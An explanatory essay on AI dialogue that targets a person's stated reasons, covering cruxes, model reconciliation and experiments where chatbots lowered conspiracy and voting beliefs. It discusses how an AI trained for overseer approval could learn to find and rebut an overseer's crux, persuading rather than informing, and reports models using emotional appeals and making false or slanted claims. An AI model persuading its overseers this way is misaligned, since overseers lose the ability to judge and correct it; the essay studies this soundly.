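# AI dialogue that targets a person's reasons: does it explain or persuade?

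## Why an AI would look for the point where a person disagrees

Belief-targeted dialogue is a conversation in which an AI system responds to the reasons a person has given for a belief. Researchers have studied it since 2023 in experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, such conversations lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The technique is also relevant to how people supervise AI. An overseer, a person who must approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, often has less information about the decision than the system does.

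Suppose an AI system has processed years of logs and every configuration file, and proposes moving a hospital's appointment records to a new database on a Saturday night. The engineer who has to approve the move has ten minutes. A full explanation would take her days to read, but she may not need one. If she objects only because she wrongly thinks the old database has to go offline during the move, one sentence is enough to answer her objection. So a system with little of its overseer's time has good reason to look for the first belief on which they differ and address only that.

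This is efficient. It is also what a good salesman does.

### Inferential distance and cruxes

The saving grows with the gap between what the two parties know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, called this gap "inferential distance" in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. It is the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to convey. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist knows from the history of science why simplicity matters, and finds the argument strong. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting, and the biologist, who hasn't noticed the missing step, decides that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky suggests that people make this mistake because humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background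 knowledge and so were never more than one step apart. The essay offers little support for this explanation, but its practical advice, that an argument has to start from something the audience already accepts, doesn't depend on it.

Finding that starting point can take much less time than explaining everything. Say an argument has twenty steps, and the listener accepts every step up to some point and none after it. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to find the first step the listener rejects, because each answer rules out about half of the remaining steps. The AI can then start its explanation at that step.

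Most everyday beliefs rest on several separate reasons rather than a chain of them, so a person can be wrong about one without it affecting the conclusion. It therefore helps to look for a crux, which is a belief that would change the person's conclusion if it changed.

Suppose Maria has decided against buying an electric car for three reasons: it costs more to buy than a petrol car, it is slow to charge, and in winter it won't reach her mother's house, 300 km away on a road with no chargers. She could afford the higher price and charge the car overnight, but she won't risk getting stranded in January with two children in the back. Only the third reason is a crux. If an adviser proved that the electric car is cheaper over five years, Maria could accept every figure and still buy a petrol car. If the adviser instead showed her that the electric car can travel 380 km at ten below zero, she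 may well change her mind, even though her other two objections remain.

Maria's list doesn't show that her third reason is the decisive one, so the adviser has to ask her something like "If the range were fine, would you buy it?"

### Double crux and its one-sided version

Double crux is a procedure for two people who want to find such beliefs together. The Center for Applied Rationality, a US non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, taught it, and Duncan Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, set it out in public. It goes roughly like this:

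1. The two people find a disagreement about some statement A. It may be a flat contradiction or a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific test case.
3. Each of them looks for their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. They want a second statement, B, on which they also disagree and which is a crux for both of them.
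4. They imagine B settled each way and check that it really would move them.
5. They repeat the exercise on B, and then on whatever lies under B, until they reach something that they can look up or test.

Sabien's example is school uniforms. One person thinks pupils should wear them (A) because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes (B). The other thinks B is false, but would accept A if B were true. The first person accepts "if not B, then not A" and the second accepts "if B, then A", so together their views imply that A is true if and only if B is. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that this makes B equivalent to A, and asked how an equivalent statement could explain anything. I think most users of the method would reply that B is easier to check.

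A researcher can measure whether pupils in uniform tease each other less about clothes, but not whether schools "should" have uniforms. Sabien counts it as success when both people agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms reduce this teasing, even before anyone has checked whether they do.

There is little evidence for the method. Sabien concedes in the later handbook version that it has not yet been formally studied, and another reader suspected that the cruxes themselves help little, and that people argue better because they have something to do other than win. A person's view may also not rest on a single crux. Sabien mentions people who have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds.

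The most important feature of double crux for AI is that both parties show their cruxes. People who argue to win have a reason to hide theirs, and may bury the real one in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. In double crux, each person gives up that protection because the other does too. Sabien also describes a weak version, in which only one party knows the method, and warns that a request for underlying reasons "sounds like a trap" to a hostile listener. He recommends that the person asking go first by laying out their own beliefs, pointing to where they are uncertain and visibly taking in what the other person says.

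A language model that collects a person's reasons and then rebuts them skips all of that. Once Maria has mentioned the drive to her mother's, the adviser knows which single claim will change her mind, but she doesn't know what would make it recommend petrol, so she can't easily correct it if it is wrong. She has also given it the information that a dishonest adviser would most want.

### Explaining only the difference

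Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, arrived at a precise version of the same idea. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of edits to what a person believes. Let $\mathcal{M}^H$ be the person's model of the task and $\pi^*$ the robot's plan, which is the cheapest plan in the robot's own model. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of edits that turns $\mathcal{M}^H$ into a model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ in which

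$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The plan is at least as good as any other in the edited model. Every edit must also match the robot's model.

Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso as well. A person who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm and thinks the step is wasted. The shortest explanation is that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked. The plan now makes sense to her, but she still doesn't know about the torso. If she later discovers that the torso must be down too, the plan will look wrong again, because she'll expect a separate step to lower it.

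An explanation can be much shorter than a full list of the differences between the two models. In two of the three test domains, the simulated person's model differed from the robot's in ten places, and the shortest explanation needed between one and three edits. In the third domain, the models differed in five places and the explanation needed four or five edits. No human listener took part in these tests; the simulated person was a copy of the planning model with parts deleted.

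The search stops as soon as the robot's plan looks best to the person, even if she is still wrong about other things. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this line of research, acknowledges that one could call such minimal explanations lies by omission, since they may rely on the listener's false beliefs. The rule that edits must match the robot's model is also important, because Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without it could produce explanations that are false according to its own model.

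The 2017 method also assumes that the AI already knows the person's model. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) instead has the AI work out that model through rounds of dialogue, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it asks for reasons. It assumes that both sides are truthful, but whether the AI is truthful is much of what an overseer needs to find out.

Some designs let the listener object. The 2024 book describes a planning assistant called RADAR. A fire commander using it asks why her plan contains extra calls to the fire chief. RADAR answers that the chief must be notified before big engines or rescuers go out. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, so RADAR changes its model and plans again. In this respect the exchange is like double crux and unlike one-sided dialogue, because the listener's objection can change the other side's position.

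Some evidence from real people suggests that aiming at the disagreement can teach them something. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 participants to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants did five tasks alone, then fourteen with or without AI help, depending on their group, and then five more alone. One group saw ordinary explanations listing the points for the AI's choice. For another group, the system predicted which exercise a layperson would probably pick and explained only how the AI's choice differed from it. After adjustment for starting scores, the group shown these differences got 47% of the final five tasks right, compared with 39% for the group with ordinary explanations and 32% for a group that never had AI help.

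The researchers scored those answers for correctness, with no AI advice on the screen, so the gain can't be mere deference. But the system used one model of the average layperson and never asked anyone for their reasons. Another group saw explanations that compared the AI's choice with a random alternative. That group scored 41%, and the gap between that and 47% was only marginally significant, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from guessing the disagreement correctly. The study also measured only short-term learning.

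### Reasons and traits

Belief-targeted dialogue is easy to confuse with trait-based targeting, an older method that fits a message to a person's age, party, personality or values. A car maker that knows Maria is a cautious 44-year-old mother might show her an advertisement about crash safety. It would show the same advertisement to every cautious 44-year-old mother, including those who worry only about the price. A belief-targeted adviser, by contrast, works from the reasons people state, so it would give Maria and a reckless 20-year-old student the same answer if both had to make the same winter drive.

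The difference between reasons and traits matters because a reason can be mistaken. A reason such as "the car won't get there" is true or false, so an adviser can address it with evidence, which isn't possible with a trait such as Maria's age. An appeal to reasons therefore looks more respectable than an appeal to traits, and often is, but an adviser who knows someone's crux knows where to push as well as what to explain.

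People's stated reasons may also not be their real ones. Sabien imagines defending school dress codes on two grounds and then seeing good evidence against both. He might drop the belief, or he might discover that he had other reasons for it. A commenter on his post argued that in politics and religion the crux is very often a feeling, whatever arguments people give.

### Explaining, persuading and manipulating

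Three working definitions are enough to sort the cases, though they are rougher than the formal accounts of manipulation. Explaining is giving a listener what they need to judge a question well, whatever they conclude. Persuading is trying to bring a listener to a conclusion chosen in advance, honestly or not. Manipulating is moving a listener toward a conclusion in a way that does not depend on whether it is true or well supported. Persuasion can be honest. For example, a doctor who has decided that a patient should take a drug, and argues for it from sound trial results, is persuading without manipulating.

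An observer sometimes can't tell explaining from persuading. Suppose the car really does cover 380 km in the cold. An adviser who wants Maria to decide well would tell her so because her decision depends on it, and an adviser who earns a commission on electric cars would tell her so because it will close the sale. Either way, Maria buys the car. The advisers would behave differently only if the real figure were 250 km. The first would tell her that, and she would buy a petrol car, while the second would start talking about running costs. A transcript of the actual conversation can't show what the adviser would have said if the facts had been different.

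This problem can arise even if an AI system has none of a salesman's motives. If its developers rewarded it in training whenever an overseer approved its proposals, it could become very good at finding and answering an overseer's objection. Whenever the proposal was sound, its answers might look exactly like good explanations. A higher approval rate wouldn't show whether the AI was explaining or just persuading. Researchers need to test whether an overseer whose crux the AI has found becomes more likely to approve when the AI is right and more likely to refuse when it is wrong, or just more likely to approve.

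## Experiments that measure belief before and after a tailored dialogue

In the best-known experiments on belief-targeted dialogue, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand first asked whether a conversation about a person's own reasons can change a firmly held belief at all. They chose conspiracy theories because many psychologists thought evidence couldn't change believers' minds. On that view, a conspiracy theory meets a psychological need, such as certainty or control, so believers ignore facts that threaten it.

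Costello and his co-authors suspected that standard rebuttals fail because people believe the same theory for different reasons, which a single rebuttal may not address. Committed believers also often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A language model can draw on a huge amount of information and respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

### How the experiment worked

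Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) asked paid online volunteers in the US to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had led them to it. Suppose one of them, Paul, writes that the US government secretly demolished the World Trade Center, and gives as evidence that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo restates his theory in one sentence, and Paul rates his confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or above and agreed that the summary was accurate.

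They then randomly assigned 60% of these people to discuss their theory with an AI model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The model's instructions contained Paul's theory, his reasons and his rating, and directed it to "very effectively persuade" him that he was wrong. The model had no web access. Paul's written reasons were the opening message, and three rounds of replies followed, taking 8.4 minutes on average. The model's messages often ran to hundreds of words. A reply to Paul might be that steel doesn't have to melt for a tower to fall, because it loses about half its strength at around 600°C. Someone who believed the same theory because a third tower collapsed without being struck by a plane would get a different answer. At the end, each person rated the same sentence again.

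The other 40% discussed a neutral topic with the same model for three rounds: the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. This control group shows how much ratings shift when people chat with an AI and answer the same question twice, but not how much they shift because of being argued with.

By the working definitions above, this was persuasion, since the researchers chose the conclusion before the dialogue began. It also targeted stated reasons, which may not be cruxes. For example, nobody asked Paul whether he would drop his theory if he were wrong about steel.

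### How far beliefs moved

In the first experiment, in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed their theory than in the control group. As a percentage of its starting level, belief fell by 21% in the discussion group and 1% in the control group. In a larger second experiment, in February and March, the difference was 12.3 points, and belief fell by 19% in the discussion group and 3% in the control group.

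The second experiment also addressed two weaknesses in the first. Participants in January had rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before describing their own, which might have given them ideas, so the researchers dropped that step. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers.

Another worry is that people were reacting to the AI's wording of their theory rather than to the theory itself. In the first experiment, 303 people had described a theory that closely matched one of the 15 they had already rated. Their belief in the standard version fell by 12 points more than in the control group, so the AI's wording can't account for most of the effect.

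The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged theories. Relative to the control group, belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election fell by about 11 points, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by about 12. The effect was smaller (5.8 points) among people who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world. People who trusted AI more changed their ratings more, which suggests that some of the effect could be deference to the AI. But even for people with minimal trust in AI, the researchers' statistical model typically predicted a fall of about 10 points.

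Costello and his co-authors contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant drift back toward the original belief at either point. About a third of participants had dropped out by two months, but the researchers still found an effect of 12.7 points when they assumed that all the dropouts had returned to their starting belief.

People who had discussed their own theory also believed less in other conspiracy theories afterward. Their average belief in the 15 popular theories, excluding any that matched their own, fell by 3 points, while the control group's rose by 1.6 points. Two months later, average belief in the group that had discussed their own theory was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, the conversations also made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, but didn't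 significantly reduce their willingness to join a protest supporting it.

This spillover could mean that people had learned to demand better evidence, or that they had become more doubtful of anything that sounds like a conspiracy, including real ones. The first experiment allowed a partial check because participants also rated three true conspiracy theories, including one about MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. If people had become better judges, the gap between their belief in true and false theories should have widened. It widened by 1.5 points more than in the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

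### Whether the AI's claims were true

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine sample conversations on each of the 11 main kinds of theory. The checker rated 127 of the AI's 128 claims in them (99.2%) true and the other misleading, and found no political bias in any of the claims.

The fact-check is good evidence that the model wasn't persuading people by making things up. But 128 claims is a small sample for more than a thousand conversations. Even if the claims were chosen at random, the real share of misleading claims could be as high as about 4%. The checker also assessed only the claims the model made, so the check can't show whether the model left out relevant facts.

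Costello and his co-authors also had GPT-4 Turbo classify the tactics in each conversation. By its ratings, 83% of the conversations made extensive use of evidence for a non-conspiratorial explanation, while emotional and social tactics were much rarer. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against human ratings.

### The 2026 correction

The published numbers have since needed correcting. The original abstract reported 2,190 participants, but the two samples in the methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

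*Science*, which published the article, first issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a problem while the editors look into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the published analysis code. An error in merging code had also added stray rows to the public dataset.

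In September 2026 the authors posted a correction in their public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It reduced the screened samples to 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Most of the reduction was in the second experiment, which lost 207 people, or 13%. The primary analyses cover the 2,044 people in the corrected samples who gave ratings both before and after the conversation.

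The main conclusions stayed the same. The corrected abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that was present two months later, a spillover to other theories, and a change in intended behaviour. The data record's summary gives no new estimates for the individual experiments, so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points and the other detailed results from 2024 may have changed slightly.

A reanalysis by the original authors can fix errors in the data, but it can't show that the effect would appear again with new participants. Some independent evidence suggests that it would. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

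### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Much of the same team then tried the method on beliefs that are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. This time the AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

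The participants' reasons varied widely. One of the six theories was the "Great Replacement", which in this version accuses Jews of plotting to replace white Christians. 60% of the claims that participants made in support of it were each made by only one person, so a leaflet answering the ten most common arguments would have missed most of them.

The researchers also added a third group, whose members didn't discuss their belief but read a message saying it had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The message gave no arguments or evidence. The full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the message. The message alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points, so nearly a third of the conversation's total effect might have come from the label rather than from arguments or evidence.

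Here the change faded somewhat. Among those who argued with the AI, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight afterwards, then rose to 70.3 about five weeks later. Belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, so the gap between the groups had narrowed by more than this 2.9-point rise. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

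The study also measured how favourably people felt toward Jews. The conversation made no significant difference overall. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group, but a simple comparison of the groups at follow-up found no significant difference. An argument about facts may therefore reduce prejudice as well as belief, but the evidence that the effect on prejudice lasts is weak.

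### Events that are still unfolding

The theories in these experiments were old enough that people had already collected evidence against them. David Rand told New Atlas, for *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, that plenty of material debunks the classic theories and that the model is good at pulling it together. The model has much less material to draw on when a theory is about a shooting that happened a few days earlier.

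*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views about a recent event. The first, with 472 people, took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, took place 6 to 8 days after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Half of the participants discussed their view with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the AI.

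The dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to the cats-and-dogs group. These effects were about half the size of the earlier ones. The fact list lowered belief by only about 1 point. But a list differs from a conversation in several ways, so this comparison can't establish that tailoring caused the larger drop.

The model's tactics are more revealing. The researchers had a language model sort the sentences in the conversations by tactic, and validated the method with human raters. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on facts and logic than it had with older theories. It said more about how little anyone knew yet, asked more questions and recommended credible sources more often. An honest explainer would do roughly the same with so little evidence, and people reacted sensibly. Their belief in a plot fell, but their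 trust in the official account, which barely existed at the time, didn't rise.

The Kirk conversations are harder to read as pure explanation. More was known about that shooting, and the model used those facts, but it also emphasized the harm that conspiracy theories do more than usual. In one example of this tactic from the two experiments, the model claimed that unfounded theories disrespect "the victims and their families". That may be a good reason to keep a theory to oneself, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false, because the model could make the same appeal if the theory were true. To the extent that such appeals lowered people's belief, they fit the working definition of manipulating.

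The model also wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of those people were among the believers in the main analysis, and leaving them out made no real difference to the immediate results. But the error shows that the 2024 fact-check is weak evidence of how accurate a model will be about very recent events.

The researchers later asked participants about new events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first one with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations did not change beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who answered the follow-up.

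### How many people stopped believing

A 20% reduction means that the average rating fell by a fifth, not that one believer in five gave up their theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy beliefs, has objected that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and the data support him. In the first 2024 experiment, nearly three-quarters of those who argued with the AI still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. The other 27.4% ended up below 50 on the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

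Whether this matters depends on how the belief is used. Someone who is less sure of a theory may share it less often, even if they still lean toward it. An overseer usually has to approve or refuse. If the engineer from the first section is 85% sure that a database move is unsafe, a drop of 17 points leaves her at 68%, and she will probably still refuse. If she starts at 60%, the same drop leaves her at 43%, and she may approve it. The average change in belief is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions an AI could reverse.

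### Paid volunteers and polite answers

The participants were also unusual. They were Americans who take online surveys for money and were willing to write about their beliefs and read several long messages from an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that people active in conspiracy groups might react differently, and that many committed believers would never open such a chat. When they repeated the experiment with a less attentive pool of survey-takers, they found an effect of 11 points.

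In the Trump experiment, 32 paid participants dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the chat about pets and none from the fact list. The researchers treated the dropouts' beliefs as unchanged, which guards against exaggerating the effect.

Getting people to take part is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to debunk conspiracy theories in public. It matters less for AI oversight, because an overseer has to read what the system writes as part of her job. In this respect, she is more like a paid participant than a conspiracy theorist at home.

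People may also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, since the AI's aim was fairly obvious. Rabb and colleagues say that their bare message rules this out, because it also told people that their belief was unwelcome, yet had a much smaller effect than the conversation. This argument is good but goes a little too far. A person might feel far more pressure to give some ground after several minutes with a patient partner who has answered every point than after a few seconds spent reading one message.

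The follow-ups are stronger evidence because, in the 2024 experiment, ratings were still lower after two months, when participants no longer had a conversation partner to be polite to. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that participants in anonymous online experiments rarely change their answers to suit the researchers. Politeness may explain some of the immediate drop, but probably not most of it.

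### Why false beliefs make a weak test

Even if every participant was sincere and the effect would be just as large in any population, the results would fit two different accounts of what happened to Paul. He may have learned how steel behaves in a fire and seen that his main evidence doesn't support his theory. Or he may have given in to a fluent dialogue partner that had an answer for everything and would have been just as convincing if the government really had demolished the towers. Because his theory is false, his rating falls either way, just as Maria bought the electric car whichever adviser she had.

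In the second 2024 experiment, 1.2% of participants, or about 20 people, named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the model had the same instructions to argue against it. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to control, although with so few people the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. This still differed significantly from the effect on the other theories. Belief in the least plausible theories fell by 16 points, while theories one step less plausible than the true ones showed a fall of 5 points that wasn't statistically significant.

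This is the pattern we would expect if the conversations informed people. However, GPT-4 Turbo both rated the theories for plausibility and did the arguing. When someone brought up MK Ultra, the model may have conceded that it was real, or argued against it only weakly. If so, the result reflects how the model argued, not how well participants could resist a bad argument. A different model, or the same one with different instructions, might argue harder against a true theory. Testing people's resistance requires having an AI argue as well as it can for something false, as later experiments did.

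## Experiments that remove one part of the dialogue at a time

In the 2024 experiments, the AI gave Paul facts, answered the reasons he had written down, stayed patient and polite, and replied three times at length. The researchers had also told him that it was neutral. Any of these could have lowered his rating. It matters which did, because someone who changes their mind because of evidence has probably learned something, while someone swayed by a machine's friendliness or authoritative tone probably hasn't.

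Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed the conversation one part at a time to see when the effect would disappear.

### Eight versions of one conversation

Their first experiment involved 1,290 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. The standard version closely copied the 2024 conversation and again used a GPT-4 model. Each of the seven other versions changed one feature of the conversation or of how the researchers measured belief.

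The second experiment, with 903 people, used a newer model, GPT-5.2. It compared the standard conversation to a single message from the AI and to a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Version | What changed | People | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Standard | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| Inform | AI told to give accurate information, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
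| No facts | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Concise | AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Disclosed aim | People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
| Debate | People told that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| Abstract summary | Rated sentence left out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
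| Early rating | People rated their belief before giving their evidence in detail | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Standard | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 | – |
| Single message | One tailored message, with no conversation | 364 | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to +0.1) |
| Unrelated chat | Medical care, firefighters, or cats and dogs | 203 | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

The last column adjusts for people's starting beliefs. A negative number means the version worked less well than the standard one. The first experiment had no group with an unrelated chat, so all its figures probably include about a point of drift that would have happened without any argument.

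Only the no-facts version did clearly worse than the standard conversation.

### An instruction to inform

The standard instructions were to persuade the person to stop believing the theory. The "inform" instructions were to provide accurate information about the evidence, explain why particular claims were true or false, and address in detail any claims the person made, with no mention of changing anyone's mind.

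Belief fell by 11.6 points with the instruction to inform and by 10.9 with the instruction to persuade. The share of believers who ended up on the "false" side of the scale was also similar, at 17.5% and 16.5%.

To check whether the model followed the new instruction, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 tactics, such as citing credible sources or telling stories. They then grouped the tactics that tended to occur together into five families. When instructed to inform, the model did much less to build rapport, that is, to validate the person and find common ground. Its score for this family fell by 1.42 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread between conversations. It also appealed less to empathy and cited somewhat fewer sources. Its score for factual rebuttal fell by only 0.17 standard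 deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

So Paul would probably have read much the same point about hot steel in either version. The persuading AI would have been more likely to add that his distrust of the government was understandable.

The study's most important result for AI oversight is that people's beliefs changed by about the same amount under both instructions, even though the instructions gave the model different aims. A researcher who knew only the size of that change couldn't have told which instruction the model had received.

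The likely explanation is that most of these theories are false, so an informer and a persuader have reason to give the same facts, as Maria's two advisers did when the electric car really could reach her mother's house. If people had brought true theories, a good informer should have raised their confidence, while a good persuader should have lowered it. The experiment wasn't designed to make that comparison.

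The messages differed in style between the two instructions, but I doubt that an overseer could identify a persuader by its warmth for long. Removing the rapport did not make the messages detectably less persuasive, so a system trained to win approval could come to use the dry style and persuade people about as well.

The result doesn't rule out that the aim makes some difference, for two reasons. First, the instruction to inform wasn't completely neutral, because it called the person's belief a "conspiracy theory" and asked what the evidence implied about whether it was true. Second, the experiment was too small to reliably detect modest differences. For each comparison with the standard conversation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 to 7 points, more than half the standard conversation's effect. The results are compatible with the instruction to inform being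 anywhere from about a third less effective to almost 50% more effective than the instruction to persuade.

Therefore, if the aim of persuading had added two points to the effect, this would probably have gone unnoticed. A difference that small hardly matters for one conspiracy theorist, but it could matter if an AI system presents thousands of proposals to overseers who are close to undecided.

### Persuasion without facts

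In the no-facts version, the model still had to persuade people and make clear that it thought their theory was false. But it was not allowed to use counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking or any other appeal to reason.

This version of the AI relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it encouraged people to think about others, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks and the first responders. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points, and only 5.7% of believers moved to the "false" side of the scale.

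If about 1.4 points of that fall was drift, as in the second experiment, the model's stories and appeals had very little effect. They may not even explain the rest of the fall, since people also learned that the AI disagreed with them, and a message that only expressed disapproval had some effect in the experiment on antisemitic theories.

This is evidence against the most worrying account of the 2024 results. If appeals to think of the victims, which fit the working definition of manipulating, had caused most of the effect, the no-facts version should have done nearly as well as the standard one. But GPT-4 worked under an unusual restriction, and we can infer little from this result about how well a model trained specifically for emotional persuasion would do.

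It is also hard to say exactly what the model lost. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the no-facts instruction removed specific facts, citations and precise claims all at once. It also banned reasoning, which the label "no facts" doesn't mention. The standard version of the published instructions tells the model to argue "based on their reasoning", meaning the person's own reasons, but the no-facts version leaves this phrase out. The model may therefore have done worse partly because it stopped responding to what people had said.

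Among people who had received the same instructions, conversations that scored one standard deviation higher on factual rebuttal were associated with an extra 4.9-point fall in belief. The same increase in citing sources and experts was associated with an extra 3.2-point fall. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with changes in belief.

These are only correlations, and differences between the theories could explain them. Much more specific evidence exists against the claim that the moon landings were faked than against a vague claim that elites control everything. The model would therefore have more facts to offer about the moon landings, and people might also find that belief easier to give up for other reasons.

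Participants' explanations match the researchers' account. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. I wouldn't put much weight on these answers. The researchers asked what participants had found persuasive about the AI's comments, which encourages answers about content, and most people would rather say they were convinced by evidence than by a chatbot's charm.

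The first 2024 experiment provides a better clue. About 12 days after the conversation, participants answered a questionnaire about how far they thought beliefs should respond to evidence. The conversation had lowered belief by about 3.7 points more for each standard deviation increase in questionnaire score. We would expect this if people were responding to evidence, but the statistical support is weak and the conversation itself might have affected some answers.

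### Facts on both sides of an election

Even if facts produce most of the dialogue's effect, that doesn't settle whether the AI is explaining. Conspiracy theories are a special case because the available facts nearly all favour one side, while in an election both sides have facts to use.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested AI models that each argued for a political candidate in the US, Canada or Poland. Brief conversations moved potential voters in all three countries toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

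In Canada and Poland, the researchers also stopped some of the canvassing models from making factual claims. Costello and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the election study, report that this made the models dramatically less persuasive. So the result of the no-facts experiment isn't limited to conspiracy theories.

In an article on the research news site AIhub, David Rand said that the models persuaded people by making many factual claims for their side, which weren't necessarily accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. This was the case even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025).

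These results weaken the case for treating a dialogue as explanation because it relies on facts. Models arguing for opposing candidates both changed people's minds, and both relied on factual claims. At least some of the changes must therefore have depended on which model a voter happened to get. A voter who hears only the facts that favour one candidate may learn something true and still be no better at choosing between the candidates.

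The favourable 2024 fact-check is therefore a poor guide to how accurate an AI will be when it argues for an assigned side. A model arguing against a false theory can use only true statements, but a canvassing model may run out of true statements that support its side.

Participants in the election study had volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects could differ in a real campaign.

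### Who seems to be speaking

Facts can also persuade people because of who seems to be providing them. The standard conversation in the first experiment contained an average of 26 factual claims, and people had little chance to check them before rating their belief again, so they must have taken many on trust. An overseer who reads an AI's summary of years of server logs would have to do much the same.

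The 2024 results suggested that deference to the AI might explain some, but not all, of the effect. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined their second experiment with the two from 2024. They estimated that the conversation lowered belief by about 17 points among people with high trust in AI and by about 11 points among people with low trust.

When people were told the AI's aim, their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between this drop and the one in the standard conversation. However, the true effect could plausibly have been less than half the standard one, which was the case for only one other version, the one without facts.

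However, the researchers kept the sentence describing the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental" when they added the warning that it would try to persuade people. They also kept it in the debate version, so neither version shows what happens when people think the AI is biased.

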